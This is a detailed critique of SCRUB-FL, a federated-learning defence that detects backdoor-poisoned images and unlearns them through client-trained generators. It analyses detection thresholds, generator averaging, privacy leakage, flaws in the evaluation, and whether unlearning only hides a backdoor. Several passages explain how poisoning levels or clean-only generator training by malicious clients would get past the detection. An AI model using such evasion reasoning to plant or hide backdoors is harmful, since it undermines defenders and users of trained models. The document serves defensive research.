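Tran and colleagues use the number 1.5 differently. They assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned images in a class and remove 1.5 times that many images, starting with those that score highest. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the target class had 5,000 clean images and 250 or 500 poisoned ones. Removal usually left fewer than ten poisoned images, although in one test it left 57 of 250. After retraining, the attack success rate (ASR) was usually within about one percentage point of a clean model's.

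They prove that the test works if the two groups are far enough apart. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ limits the variance within each group in any direction, the averages of the two groups must satisfy

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poisoned}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{2} .$$

With 10% poisoned images, the distance between the averages has to be at least $7.7\sigma$.

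For the second test, activation clustering, the client divides each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that looks for the grouping in which images lie closest to their own cluster's average:

$$\min_{C_1,\, C_2} \sum_{k=1}^{2} \sum_{j \in C_k} \lVert a_j - \mu_k \rVert^2 .$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation vector of image $j$ and $\mu_k$ is the average of cluster $k$. The client flags the smaller cluster. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy by clustering activations when 10% of the data was poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate. Subtler triggers can be harder to separate. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel trigger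 on CIFAR-10. SCRUB-FL's experiments used patch triggers.

Wehbi and colleagues flag every image in either set, so that one test can catch what the other misses. But both tests rely on poisoned images being a minority of the class. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume this when they treat the smaller cluster as poisoned, and their experiments used poison levels between 10% and 33%.

### Which images would the tests flag?

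Wehbi and colleagues don't report how many triggered images the tests caught. The calculations below are not theirs, but they use the paper's settings.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 500 per client. A malicious client might have 50 images of each class. It adds a trigger to 150 images from classes other than the target, 30% of its data, and gives them the target label. Its target class now has 50 clean images and 150 poisoned ones. If k-means separates the two groups perfectly, the client flags the smaller cluster, which contains the 50 clean images and none of the poisoned ones.

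The spectral test has the same problem. Let $p$ be the poisoned share of the class, and suppose for simplicity that all the images in a group have the same score. If $v$ points towards the poisoned group, the two groups lie at these distances from the mean, in standard deviations:

$$z_{\text{poisoned}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad z_{\text{clean}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} .$$

With $p = 0.75$, the poisoned images are 0.58 standard deviations above the mean and the clean ones are 1.73 below it, so no image passes the threshold of 1.5. If the computer returns $-v$ instead, the signs reverse and the test flags all the clean images. Squaring the scores wouldn't help, because the clean images would have the highest squared scores.

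The result changes little if scores vary within each group. If each group's scores follow a bell curve and the group averages are six within-group standard deviations apart, the test flags fewer than one of the 150 poisoned images on average. With $-v$, it flags about 31 of the 50 clean images.

For the poisoned group to pass the threshold, $p$ has to be below $1/(1+1.5^2)$, or about 31%. Clustering requires $p$ to be below 50%. The table applies these limits to other cases. The cases with several targets are based on a client that divides its 150 triggered images equally among them and keeps all 50 clean images in each target class.

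| Client's data | Clean images in a target class | Poisoned | Smaller cluster | Poisoned group's distance above the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One target, ten equal classes | 50 | 150 | Clean | 0.58 |
| One target, which already has 200 images | 200 | 150 | Poisoned | 1.15 |
| Three targets, ten equal classes | 50 | 50 | Neither | 1.00 |
| Five targets, ten equal classes | 50 | 30 | Poisoned | 1.29 |
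| Eight targets, ten equal classes | 50 | 19 | Poisoned | 1.62 |
| One target, 43 equal classes (traffic signs) | 12 | 150 | Clean | 0.28 |

A One-to-N attack is therefore easier to detect than a One-to-One attack, because it spreads the poisoned images over several classes. Wehbi and colleagues don't say how many target classes their One-to-N attack had. An N-to-One attack has a single target class, so the first row applies to it too.

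Clients in the experiments had unequal numbers of examples per class, which sometimes makes the poisoned examples easier to detect. Clustering picks out the poisoned group if the target class made up more than 30% of the client's data before the attack. The spectral test requires more than 67.5%. If each client's mix of ten classes follows a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 0.5$, about 8% of clients exceed the 30% threshold for any given target class, and about 0.2% exceed the 67.5% threshold.

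This client would be easier to catch if it poisoned fewer images. Fewer than 50 triggered images would form the smaller cluster, and 22 or fewer would also pass the spectral threshold. Attackers may not need 150. In experiments on models of computer code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports a 100% attack success rate with 1% of the training data poisoned. SCRUB-FL's detection step might work better against such an attack than against the one in its own experiments.

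Chen et al. and Tran et al. designed their tests for one large dataset to which an attacker has contributed a small part. A malicious client's data doesn't fit that description, and pooling all clients' data wouldn't fully solve the problem. With 20 malicious clients, the pooled target class would have 5,000 clean images and 3,000 poisoned ones, which is still too many poisoned images for the spectral threshold. With 40, it would have 6,000 poisoned images, and the clean ones would again be the minority.

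All this assumes that k-means splits the class into clean and poisoned images. The 150 triggered images may come from nine different classes, so k-means might split the class some other way and put a few triggered images in the smaller cluster. Wehbi and colleagues could check this by counting the triggered images in each client's flagged set, since they planted the triggers themselves.

### What honest clients send

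K-means returns two clusters for any class, poisoned or not, so an honest client always flags some of its clean images. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the smaller cluster contained 30% to 47% of a clean class. At that rate, an honest client with 500 images flags 150 to 235 of them. The spectral test adds more, because 6.7% of images score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean if the scores follow a bell curve.

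These images dilute the malicious clients' contribution. If detection worked perfectly in the target class, a malicious client would flag all 150 of its triggered images. It would also flag between 90 and 141 of its 300 other images, so between 52% and 63% of its flagged images would carry the trigger. If 20% of clients were malicious and each client counted equally, only 10% to 13% of the data behind the combined generator would be triggered. With 40% malicious clients, the share would be between 21% and 25%.

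Chen and colleagues had ways to avoid flagging clean classes. One was the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15, though some poisoned classes scored as low as 0.09. The method they found most reliable was to retrain the model without one cluster and then use it to classify the images left out. If the cluster was poisoned, the retrained model mostly assigned its images to their true class. SCRUB-FL uses neither check. Retraining in every round would require a lot of computation from clients, but a silhouette score takes little computation and would let many honest clients send nothing.

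### Training the generator

Each client trains a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty (WGAN-GP), which Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into images. A second network, the critic $D$, learns to give real images higher scores than generated ones, and the generator learns to raise the scores of its images. In SCRUB-FL, the "real" images are the ones the client has flagged.

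The critic could widen the gap between real and generated images without learning anything, just by multiplying all its scores by 1,000. It therefore has to keep its scores from changing too steeply from one image to a similar one. The gradient penalty encourages this. In the standard form, the critic minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[D(G(z))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[D(x)\bigr] + \lambda_{\text{gp}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\Bigl[\bigl(\lVert \nabla_{\hat x} D(\hat x)\rVert_2 - 1\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

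where $\hat x$ is a random point on the line between a real image and a generated one. Gulrajani and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{gp}}$ to 10. If the gradient at $\hat x$ has length 3, the penalty is 10 × (3 − 1)² = 40.

Wehbi and colleagues write the objective as one the critic maximises, which reverses the signs of the first two terms, but they still add the penalty instead of subtracting it. Taken literally, their formula would reward the critic for very steep gradients. This is probably a mistake in the formula and not in the code. They don't give their value of $\lambda_{\text{gp}}$.

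They chose WGAN-GP for its stability and say that it trains reliably even on small datasets. There is good evidence that it is stable. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen network designs, and 189 reached a moderate score for image quality with WGAN-GP, compared with 42 with the standard GAN objective. However, those experiments used a large image collection, so they don't show whether it trains reliably on small datasets.

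A SCRUB-FL client may have about 200 flagged images. The paper doesn't give a batch size, but assuming batches of 64, the critic gets 80 training steps over 20 epochs. At Gulrajani and colleagues' usual ratio of five critic steps to one generator step, the generator gets only 16 steps per round. The client then discards the critic, so it presumably has to train a new one the next time the server picks it.

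### Averaging generators is not mixing their images

Suppose 20% of clients are malicious and send generators that always draw a bright square in the corner, while the honest clients' generators never do. If the server picks a generator at random for each of its 1,000 images, about 200 images will have a full-strength square. Now suppose the server averages the generators' weights instead, and a single weight sets the square's brightness, at 1 for malicious clients and 0 for honest ones. The average is 0.2, so all 1,000 images have a faint square. A faint trigger may activate the backdoor only weakly or not at all, and then unlearning removes little of it.

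The result of averaging can be worse when the output depends on a combination of weights. Suppose two generators each draw a square whose brightness is the product of two weights. If the weights are 1 and 1 in one generator and −1 and −1 in the other, both squares have brightness 1. Averaging the generators gives weights of 0 and 0, so the square has brightness 0.

Generators that start from the same weights are less likely to diverge like this. In SCRUB-FL's pseudocode, the server sends the averaged generator to the clients at the start of every round, presumably so that they can continue from it. According to the text, however, the server stores the generator until training ends. If clients started from scratch each round, the final generator would also reflect only the 20 clients in the last round.

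The averaging formula has a similar inconsistency. It adds up the generators of all 100 clients and divides by 100, but only 20 clients train in a round. The server would have to divide by 20, or the weights would shrink to a fifth of their proper size.

Ekblom, Listo Zec and Mogren (2022) tested the effect of averaging in *EFFGAN*. They gave each of 100 clients 600 images from only two of ten classes, and compared an averaged generator with a group of separate generators. The averaging method was *FedGAN* (2020), which also averages the critics. On clothing images, the averaged generator's output became grey, blurred and less varied as clients trained longer between rounds. On handwritten digits, it worked well with up to 5 local epochs but produced somewhat smudged images with 10.

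In the alternative method, selected clients briefly fine-tune the averaged generator on their own data and return their versions. The server keeps these versions separate and picks one at random to generate each image. The images stayed clear even with 50 local epochs.

SCRUB-FL trains for 20 epochs on about 200 flagged images, which amounts to 4,000 image presentations per round. In Ekblom and colleagues' test on digits, 5 epochs amounted to 3,000 presentations and 10 epochs to 6,000. SCRUB-FL's total therefore falls between a setting that worked and one that began to fail, but it uses colour photographs, which are harder to generate than digits. Keeping the malicious clients' generators separate would also preserve the trigger at full strength, if those clients had captured it.

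### Unlearning after the last round

The server draws 1,000 noise vectors and turns them into images $x_g$ with the averaged generator. It then adjusts the classifier to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{3}{1000\,C}\sum_{x_g}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \log p_k(x_g) \;-\; \frac{1}{500}\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_y(x) ,$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$, and the second sum covers the 500 labelled reference images. The first term is the forgetting loss, and the second is the preservation loss. Wehbi and colleagues chose the weight of 3 by experiment, to keep the preservation term from overwhelming the forgetting term.

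Nothing at this stage checks whether the generated images contain a trigger. Wehbi and colleagues argue that the method suits all three attack types because it flattens the model's predictions on whatever the generator produces. But that also includes ordinary images, if the generator has learned to produce them. If malicious clients flag their genuine target-class images, as in the example with 50 clean and 150 poisoned ones, the server may train the classifier to be less confident about the target class in general. That could lower the ASR somewhat even if no generated image contained the trigger.

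### What the server has to trust clients to do

Wehbi and colleagues assume that fewer than half the clients are malicious. These clients may poison their data and coordinate with each other, but the paper assumes they still follow the protocol by running both tests faithfully, training the generator on the result and uploading it unchanged. It also assumes that they don't know the server's defence and can't see which images the tests flag.

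This is a strong assumption about software that runs on the attacker's own device. It also conflicts with the paper's description of the attack, in which a malicious client adds its own weighted term to the classifier's training loss. Such a client could presumably change how it trains a generator too.

Wehbi and colleagues argue that malicious clients comply to avoid detection and exclusion. But the server receives only the generator's weights and cannot tell which images a client used. If a malicious client trained its generator on only clean images, the generator would look much like an honest client's. Halimi and colleagues' unlearning method has a similar weakness, since the client with the backdoor has to carry it out.

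If the server could rely on every client to run the tests, clients could simply leave the flagged images out of training, and the backdoor might never form. Chen and colleagues used their test this way, removing the poisoned images or correcting their labels. But honest clients would lose a third or more of their data to false alarms, which is one reason to prefer a generator. Another is that the tests work on a trained model's representations, so they may miss triggers in early rounds.

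### What a generator can reveal

Wehbi and colleagues say that the method strictly preserves privacy because the generator's weights encode only the general characteristics of the flagged images, not individual ones. But Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019) warn in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* that generative models tend to memorise unique training examples, which gives reason to doubt the privacy claim.

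*GAN-Leaks* (2019) measured the risk with membership inference. In the simplest version, an attacker generates many images and checks how close the nearest one is to an image that may have been in the training data. Against a WGAN-GP trained on up to 512 photographs of faces, the attack had an AUC above 0.95, so it ranked a training image above an outside image more than 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The risk fell as the training set grew. It was higher when the training set included every photograph of the chosen people, which resembles a client whose data all comes from one person.

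A SCRUB-FL client with about 200 flagged images is well within the range where the attack worked best. The server also has the generator's weights. Access to the weights made the attack in *GAN-Leaks* more accurate because the attacker could search directly for the noise that best reproduced an image. The flagged images also include those that differ most from the rest of their class, such as an unusual medical scan, and these may be easier to trace to a person.

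But a generator that has had little training may not reveal much about its training data. In a *GAN-Leaks* test with 20,000 training images, the simplest attack did barely better than guessing against the two models with the poorest image quality. Poor image quality would also make a generator less useful to SCRUB-FL, which needs it to reproduce the trigger in some detail. Classifier updates also leak information without a generator. *Res-MIA* (2026) reports successful membership inference on a federated CIFAR-10 classifier. SCRUB-FL therefore adds to an existing risk by an amount nobody has measured.

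Augenstein and colleagues' own method protects client data more strongly. Clients train only the critic and limit the length of their updates before sending them, and the server adds noise to the average. The server trains the generator using only the critic, so the generator is never exposed to client data. Augenstein and colleagues used the method to find a software bug that inverted images on half of users' phones, a task quite similar to looking for an unknown trigger.

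The privacy guarantee that Augenstein and colleagues report depends on the number of users. It is expressed as $\varepsilon$, where a smaller number means stronger protection. For a federation of 2 million users with 1,000 in each round, they calculated values between 1.48 and 2.38. Their simulation with 10 users per round had an $\varepsilon$ of about 10 million, which is no practical protection. SCRUB-FL's experiments had 20 clients per round, which is much closer to the simulation. Augenstein and colleagues also list patterns that occur in only a small part of the data as an unsolved problem for such generators, and a trigger is likely to be one of these patterns.

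Secure aggregation could also protect clients, because SCRUB-FL's server needs only the average of the generators, which secure aggregation can supply. Wehbi and colleagues don't use it, and their server sees every client's upload, but their formulas don't require this. With secure aggregation, the server would have one generator based on perhaps 4,000 flagged images from 20 clients, instead of 20 generators based on about 200 each, which should make membership inference harder.

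The server would still see the average, and if it sends the average out every round, malicious clients can study it too. Secure aggregation would also prevent the server from inspecting a suspicious generator, excluding it from the average, or keeping the generators separate as Ekblom and colleagues do.

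## How strong is the evidence that SCRUB-FL works?

The cleaned models in Wehbi and colleagues' experiments rarely responded to the trigger, whether or not the averaged generator captures it. The experiments tested each of the three types of attack with 20%, 30% and 40% malicious clients, giving nine conditions per dataset. The table shows percentages averaged over these conditions.

| Method | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Traffic signs: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: ASR | Traffic signs: ASR |
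| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 81.67 | 96.18 | 98.39 | 99.08 |
| FLAME | 56.96 | 65.21 | 67.94 | 47.22 |
| FLTrust | 65.16 | 70.87 | 68.43 | 54.78 |
| Fine-Pruning | 72.65 | 42.43 | 8.67 | 9.78 |
| Neural Cleanse | 66.98 | 37.26 | 12.70 | 8.62 |
| SCRUB-FL | 77.88 | 91.23 | 4.04 | 3.88 |

SCRUB-FL had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on both datasets and the highest accuracy of any defence. On CIFAR-10, its ASR stayed between 3.4% and 5.1% in all nine conditions, averaging 4.2% with 20% malicious clients and 4.3% with 40%. Neural Cleanse's ASR varied far more, exceeding 36% in a One-to-One attack with 40% malicious clients.

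An ASR of 4% on CIFAR-10 is close to the lowest value expected even without a backdoor. A model with 77.88% accuracy gets about 22% of clean images wrong, and if those errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, it assigns about 2.5% of images to the target label. On traffic signs, which have 43 classes, the same calculation gives 0.2%. The measured ASR there is 3.88%, almost 20 times as high, so the trigger may still have some effect.

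The 4% ASR on CIFAR-10 is also puzzling because SCRUB-FL trains the model towards equal probabilities. If this made its labels for triggered images arbitrary, about 10% of them would get the target label. The lower figure suggests that the model recovered the correct answer for many triggered images, or became less likely to give the target label to any image. Wehbi and colleagues don't report what share of triggered images the model classified correctly, which would help distinguish these explanations. Other researchers do report it. *UPGP* (2026), a clean-up method for centrally trained models, reduced the average ASR by 96.34 percentage points and raised the share classified correctly by 83.68 points.

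Accuracy on each class would help too, because an average over ten classes hides a large loss in one of them. If the whole loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a single target class, accuracy on that class would have fallen from about 82% to 44%.

### What the ablation isolates

Wehbi and colleagues ran an ablation study on CIFAR-10, removing each of the two detection tests in turn to see how much it contributed. The percentages below are averages of their nine results for each version.

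| Detection on clients | Clean accuracy | Range | ASR | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both tests | 77.9 | 74.5–79.8 | 4.0 | 3.4–5.1 |
| Spectral test only | 77.0 | 68.5–80.2 | 5.3 | 3.9–9.3 |
| Clustering only | 70.7 | 63.0–78.2 | 5.8 | 2.4–9.8 |

Using both tests gave a lower ASR than clustering alone and than the spectral test alone, in eight of the nine conditions for each comparison. If the second test made no difference, eight or more wins out of nine would happen only about 2% of the time, assuming the conditions are independent. So the combination probably helps a little.

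But the differences are small compared with the whole effect. Clean-up with both tests lowered the ASR by 94.4 points from the undefended model's 98.4%, and clean-up with either test alone lowered it by about 93 points. Each test may find enough triggered images by itself, or neither may matter much and the reduction may come from parts that all three versions share, such as the reference images and the forgetting loss. The ablation can't distinguish these explanations, because every version had a generator trained on flagged images.

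The result for the version with only the spectral test suggests that the content of the generated images may have had little to do with removing the backdoor. If scores follow a bell curve, that test flags about 33 of a client's 500 images, whereas the two tests together flag around 200. A generator is unlikely to learn much from 33 images in 20 epochs, yet the ASR was only 1.3 points higher than with both tests, and one condition accounts for half of that difference. This explanation also fits the calculation that malicious clients in these experiments would often flag clean images instead of triggered ones.

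The accuracy results suggest that a poor generator can damage performance on the ordinary task, even if removing the backdoor doesn't require a good one. Detection doesn't affect how clients train the classifier, so all three versions could have started the clean-up from the same converged model. If they did, the low accuracy with clustering alone, 63% in the worst case, must come from the generated images. Wehbi and colleagues don't say whether they reused the same models or trained new ones for each version. If they trained new ones, some of the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

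The accuracies in the SCRUB-FL paper's text also differ from those in its ablation table. For a One-to-One attack with 40% malicious clients, the text gives 38.08% without the spectral test and 68.96% with both tests, a gap of 31 points. The table gives 69.08% and 76.96%, a gap of 8 points. The table is probably right about the full method, because its nine accuracies for that method average exactly the 77.88% in the main results. With 68.96% in place of 76.96%, the average would be 76.99%.

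The text also reports that the full method had the lowest ASR in six conditions, but the table shows seven. It describes Fine-Pruning's ASR on CIFAR-10 as slightly lower than SCRUB-FL's, when Fine-Pruning's was more than twice as high. None of these errors changes the ranking of the methods, but they make it harder to rely on details that readers can't check.

### The 500 clean images

Wehbi and colleagues claim in their abstract that the server doesn't need a large clean dataset. In their formal problem statement, they set the stricter goal of producing a clean model without access to clean data on the server. Their experiments don't meet that condition, since the server trained on 500 clean, labelled images. They list the need for clean labelled data as a drawback of Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse, but leave reducing SCRUB-FL's own need for it to future work.

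The 500 reference images came from the test set, and Wehbi and colleagues don't say whether they left them out when they scored the cleaned model. A model usually does better on images it has just trained on, but the possible error is small. If the scores included all 500 and the model classified every one correctly, its accuracy on the other 9,500 CIFAR-10 test images would be 76.7% instead of 77.9%. On traffic signs, with 12,630 test images, it would be 90.9% instead of 91.2%. The ASR on CIFAR-10 would rise from 4.0% to at most 4.3%.

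A larger concern is that it is unclear how much of the backdoor the clean images removed by themselves, because Wehbi and colleagues ran no control that trained the model on the reference images alone. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) shows why such a control matters by comparing pruning followed by fine-tuning with fine-tuning alone. For a face-recognition model, fine-tuning alone cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%, so that result is no evidence that pruning helps. For traffic signs, fine-tuning alone left the success rate at 92.1%, while adding pruning brought it to 28.8%.

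500 clean images may be enough to weaken a backdoor substantially. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) reports large reductions in ASR with no loss of accuracy using 1% of the clean training data (500 images on CIFAR-10). The method unlearns on clean data to find suspicious neurons, then resets and retrains them. It worked against 12 kinds of backdoor in centrally trained models, without a generator or any evidence about the trigger.

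Plain fine-tuning can also work if the attacker has poisoned enough of the data. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023), it removed a simple patch backdoor when at least 10% of the training data was poisoned but failed at 5% or less. Retraining only the last layer brought the ASR below 5% at the higher poisoning rates and reduced accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

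In SCRUB-FL's experiments, each malicious client poisoned 30% of its data, so about 6% of all the training data carried a trigger when 20% of clients were malicious, and 12% when 40% were. If the same thresholds applied to federated models, fine-tuning on clean images might explain the result with 40% malicious clients, but would be less likely to explain the result with 20%.

SCRUB-FL's ASR was nearly the same at both levels, which counts somewhat against this explanation. The small amount of training also counts against it. With batches of 64, ten epochs on 500 images take only 80 steps, at a tenth of the clients' learning rate. In earlier tests on centrally trained models, gentle fine-tuning with many more images often left the backdoor working.

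Having too few clean images might also explain the loss of accuracy. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) found in *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* that fine-tuning a model's weights on a small clean set lowers accuracy, mainly because the model overfits, adapting too closely to those few images. They instead adjust masks that scale the neurons' activity, and report that this can remove a backdoor with a single image per class. SCRUB-FL's reference set averages 50 images per class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 12 on traffic signs, where the model lost more accuracy.

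Wehbi and colleagues also don't say what they measured when choosing a weight of 3 for the forgetting loss, and they show no results for other values. If they measured the attack success rate with the real trigger, they used information that a deployed server wouldn't have.

### How the rival methods scored elsewhere

SCRUB-FL's advantage also depends on whether the four other methods were tested fairly. All of them did much better in the papers that introduced them. The table compares the results, in per cent, on the dataset where the difference is clearest.

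| Method and dataset | Original paper: clean accuracy | ASR | SCRUB-FL's tests: clean accuracy | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAME, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 57.0 | 67.9 |
| FLTrust, CIFAR-10 | 82 | 2 | 65.2 | 68.4 |
| Fine-Pruning, traffic signs | 87.3 | 28.8 | 42.4 | 9.8 |
| Neural Cleanse, traffic signs | 92.9 | 0.1 | 37.3 | 8.6 |

Fine-Pruning's 28.8% is the share of triggered images that the model classified wrongly. It isn't a true attack success rate (ASR), because the attacker in that test had no particular target label.

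SCRUB-FL's experiments tested FLAME and FLTrust under harder conditions than earlier experiments did. Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients. They also tested it with very uneven data and found an ASR of 0%, but only for a single round on a model close to convergence. In SCRUB-FL's experiments, the attackers could contribute throughout 300 rounds, and adding FLAME's noise from the first round would harm a model that was still untrained.

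The attack in *FLTrust* multiplied the malicious updates by the number of clients, and FLTrust's rescaling step cancels that multiplication. In SCRUB-FL's experiments, malicious clients poisoned their data but otherwise trained normally, so their updates were closer to honest ones in length and direction. The server's trusted dataset had 100 images in FLTrust's original tests, but Wehbi and colleagues don't say how many they used.

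Other groups have also found that these two methods let backdoors through. In *FedBAP* (2025), with 10% of clients malicious, three attacks on a CIFAR-10 model defended by FLTrust had average success rates of 88.57%, 29.26% and 100%. With a different neural network, the rates were 8.66%, 6.00% and 100%. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) found that in models that detect network intrusions, defences based on trust scores cut a strong backdoor's success rate from 99.9% to 40–59% on one dataset but didn't stop the same trigger on another.

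FLAME's results also vary widely. *BackDFL* (2026) tests defences in decentralised federated learning, where clients exchange models without a central server. Averaged over all attacks and datasets, FLAME had the lowest ASR in the benchmark, at 34.1%. One attack, which optimises its trigger, succeeded more than 67% of the time against every defence on CIFAR-10, but less than 10% of the time against FLAME on traffic-sign data mixed evenly across clients. In an earlier test by Yang and colleagues, where the data was as uneven across clients as in SCRUB-FL's test, FLAME had an ASR of 93.8%. The ASRs of 47% to 68% that Wehbi and colleagues report for both methods are therefore plausible.

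Researchers sometimes make mistakes when reproducing a rival's method. Nguyen and colleagues describe a team that implemented only FLAME's clustering step, without the clipping and noise, and then claimed its attack could bypass FLAME. The team later corrected the claim.

The scores for the two clean-up methods are harder to believe. In SCRUB-FL's experiments, Fine-Pruning lowered accuracy by almost 54 points. In the *Fine-Pruning* paper, the method never lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and on traffic signs it raised accuracy from 84.9% to 87.3%. Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons in one layer of a traffic-sign model without fine-tuning, which lowered accuracy by 5.06 points.

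Although federated models trained on uneven data may well be harder to prune, Fine-Pruning has a rule that stops pruning before accuracy falls too far, and a server with a clean validation set would notice its model misreading more than half of all traffic signs. Either Wehbi and colleagues set a very loose threshold, or fine-tuning on a small dataset caused the loss of accuracy. They give no pruning threshold, learning rate or number of clean images for either method.

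Wang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse's unlearning step was generally insensitive to the amount of data, which suggests that a shortage of clean images did not cause its low accuracy. The claim that SCRUB-FL is more than twice as accurate as the other two methods on traffic signs is the weakest part of the comparison. It would be more convincing if all three methods had used the same 500 images and stopped at the same loss of accuracy.

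### Attackers and triggers outside the tests

The papers that introduced three of the four rival methods also tested attackers who knew the defence. *FLTrust* describes an attacker who knows the whole system, including every honest update, and tries to reduce the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this attacker raised the error rate only from 18% to 20%. To test FLAME, Nguyen and colleagues varied how much data each malicious client poisoned, to blur the boundary between malicious and honest models. FLAME's clustering step failed to stop the backdoor, but clipping and noise reduced its success rate to 0%.

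*Fine-Pruning* shows how much such a test can reveal. Its attacker placed the backdoor in neurons that clean images also use. Pruning then lowered face-recognition accuracy below 23% before it weakened the backdoor, and the researchers added fine-tuning partly for this reason. SCRUB-FL has not been tested this way. The most relevant test would use an attacker who trains the generator on harmless images, but Wehbi and colleagues assume that attackers don't do this.

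The experiments also used only patch triggers. Ordinary fine-tuning removes some patches but often fails on subtler patterns, so a method that works on patches might not work on a blended or semantic trigger. *When Does Trust Help?* recommends that researchers at least vary the trigger's strength and repeat each experiment with several random seeds. They should then compare methods on the same seeds, because a lucky division of data or choice of clients can favour one method.

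Wehbi and colleagues report one number per condition, with no standard deviations. Some accuracies in the ablation change by more than ten points between neighbouring conditions without a clear pattern. With the spectral test alone, for example, accuracy in the One-to-N attack was 78.8% with 30% malicious clients and 68.5% with 40%. Random variation between runs could be that large, but it is unlikely to explain a fall in ASR from 98% to 4% in nine conditions.

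As of October 2026, SCRUB-FL appears to have no independent replication, public code or revised paper. *When Does Trust Help?* reports a failed attempt to transfer another published defence and concludes that results in its field are hard to reproduce without code. Code for SCRUB-FL would also clarify how it treats the sign of the spectral score and whether clients continue training the averaged generator.

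### Experiments that would identify the cause

A fairly small set of experiments could show what removes the backdoor. Researchers would save each backdoored model when training ends and clean up copies of it in five ways. Each copy would get the same 500 reference images, number of steps and learning rate, and only the images in the forgetting loss would differ.

| Images in the forgetting loss | What the result would show |
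| --- | --- |
| None | How much the clean reference images remove |
| Random noise | Whether equal probabilities on any unusual input are enough |
| Images from a generator trained only by honest clients | Whether flagged images without triggers are enough |
| Images from SCRUB-FL's generator | The effect of the full method |
| Real images with the real trigger | How well a perfect generator would do |

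The comparison between the third and fourth rows matters most. Both generators learn from images that the two tests flagged, but only SCRUB-FL's can learn the trigger. If SCRUB-FL's generator leads to a clearly lower ASR, the evidence from malicious clients is helping. The researchers know which clients are honest, so they can train both generators in one run by having the server keep a second average of only the honest clients' generators.

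The last row is similar to the "exact purification" control in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), in which a defender who knows the trigger fine-tunes the model on real triggered images with correct labels. A test of SCRUB-FL should instead use equal probabilities as the target, as in the other rows, so that only the images change. If real triggers worked no better than noise, a more accurate generator would not help.

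A first test would need only One-to-One attacks with 20% and 40% malicious clients, because plain fine-tuning is more likely to work at the higher level. Five training runs at each level on both datasets would make 20 runs, about as many as the 18 conditions in SCRUB-FL's main results. If two kinds of clean-up worked equally well, a given one would win all five runs about 3% of the time by chance. Trying forgetting weights of 1 and 10 as well as 3 would show whether the ranking depends on the weight.

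The extra clean-ups take very little computation. On CIFAR-10, the clients process about 30 million images while training the classifier (20 clients each train on 500 images for 10 epochs in each of 300 rounds). One clean-up processes 15,000 images, or 0.05% as many. The main extra computation is training the second generator.

For each cleaned model, researchers should report accuracy on every class, the ASR and the share of triggered images classified correctly, using a test set that excludes the 500 reference images. They should also count how many triggered images each client flagged. If clean images or noise worked as well as SCRUB-FL's generator, the server could drop client-side detection and generators, and clients would not have to upload anything that might reveal their flagged images.

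## Does unlearning erase a backdoor or only hide it?

SCRUB-FL's attack success rate (ASR) of about 4% means that the original trigger rarely works on the cleaned model. But the model may still respond to the trigger internally, because a change in a late layer can keep the trigger's signal from affecting the output while earlier layers still carry it.

To see how this can happen, split the weight $v$ behind the yellow-square backdoor into two. Let $w_1$ link the square to a hidden neuron and $w_2$ link that neuron to "speed limit", so that $v = w_1 w_2$. In the backdoored model, $w_1$ is 2 and $w_2$ is 1. The server then trains the model to stop giving "speed limit" on images with the square. If $g$ is the gradient on the score for "speed limit", the gradients on the two weights are

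$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_1} = g\,w_2, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_2} = g\,w_1 .$$

Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so $w_2$ at first falls twice as fast as $w_1$. With small steps, $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ stays at its starting value of 3. If training stops when $w_2$ has fallen to 0.1, $w_1$ is still 1.73 and $v$ is 0.17, well below the 0.5 needed for the trigger to work. The ASR is low, but the hidden neuron still responds to the square 87% as strongly as before.

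### Three tests beyond the attack success rate

Researchers can test for a hidden backdoor by checking whether hidden-layer activity still separates triggered inputs from clean ones, how quickly the backdoor returns when the model trains on a few triggered examples, and whether altered versions of the trigger work. The table applies these three tests to the two-weight example. In the model that was never attacked, both weights are 0.1. Retraining uses steps of size 0.1, with $g$ fixed at −1.

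| Test | Cleaned model | Never attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden neuron's response to the square | 1.73 | 0.1 |
| Retraining steps until the trigger works | 2 | 21 |
| $v$ for an altered square that activates the neuron four times as strongly | 0.69 | 0.04 |

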